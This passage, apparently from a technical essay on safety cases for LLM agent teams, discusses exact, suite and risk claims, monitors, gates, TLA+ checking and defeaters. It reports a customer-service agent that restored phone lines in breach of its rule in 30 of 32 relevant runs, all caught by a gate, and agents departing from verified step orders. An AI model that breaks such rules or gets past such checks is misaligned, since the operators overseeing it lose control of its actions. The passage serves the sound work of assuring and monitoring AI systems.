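Each assumption needs its own evidence, and there is very little for the last one. The monitor doesn't enforce the order of steps, and the benchmark suggests that agents sometimes depart from it. Mutual exclusion can therefore be listed in the safety case as a property of the running team, provided the locks work and agents can't bypass them, but deadlock freedom can be listed only as a property of the model. Test results on deadlock in the running team belong in a separate entry.

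Huang distinguishes such entries by type of claim. An exact claim covers every run of a system under stated assumptions, a suite claim covers a named set of tests, and a risk claim limits the probability of failure in a stated kind of use. His example is a customer-service agent for a phone company that must not restore a line once it has seen that the contract has ended. The agent saw such a record in 32 of 456 recorded runs and restored the line in 30 of those 32. A gate replayed on the recordings rejected all 30 attempts. Huang records the rule as an exact claim for a system with the gate, assuming that every relevant call passes through the gate and that the information it checks is still current when the call runs. The rule fails for the system without the gate. Evidence about one system doesn't transfer to the other without further argument, and the same is true of a TLA+ model and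 the running agents.

The agent never broke the rule against making more than one call per message in 456 runs. But the runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks. Treating the tasks as the independent units, Huang can only say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 2.6%.

If the deployment can grow beyond the checked instance, the extrapolation row needs a supporting argument. It could cite a cutoff theorem and show that the protocol meets each of its conditions, cite a proof by inductive invariant, or show that the extra agents belong to separate teams with no shared state. An engineer who relies on the small scope hypothesis should present it as a judgement about likely faults and give evidence that it applies to this protocol. Without any of these, the row should make no claim about larger teams.

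The entry should also list what would invalidate it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does this in a worked safety case for a coding agent, listing "defeaters" next to the claims they could undo. The survey team's defeaters include an eighth agent, an undeclared channel and an edited prompt. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, recommends monitoring whether a deployed system stays within the conditions its evidence supports, and restricting or rechecking it when it doesn't.

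The list should also include a new version of the LLM. Lee and colleagues warn that an outside provider may update a model without telling the organisation that uses it, so the assured configuration may not stay fixed. The TLC result would still hold after such an update, but the evidence that agents follow the verified steps might not. When Xia and colleagues replaced gpt-5-mini with the weaker gpt-5-nano, the monitor rejected 2,350 operations, up from 1,354.
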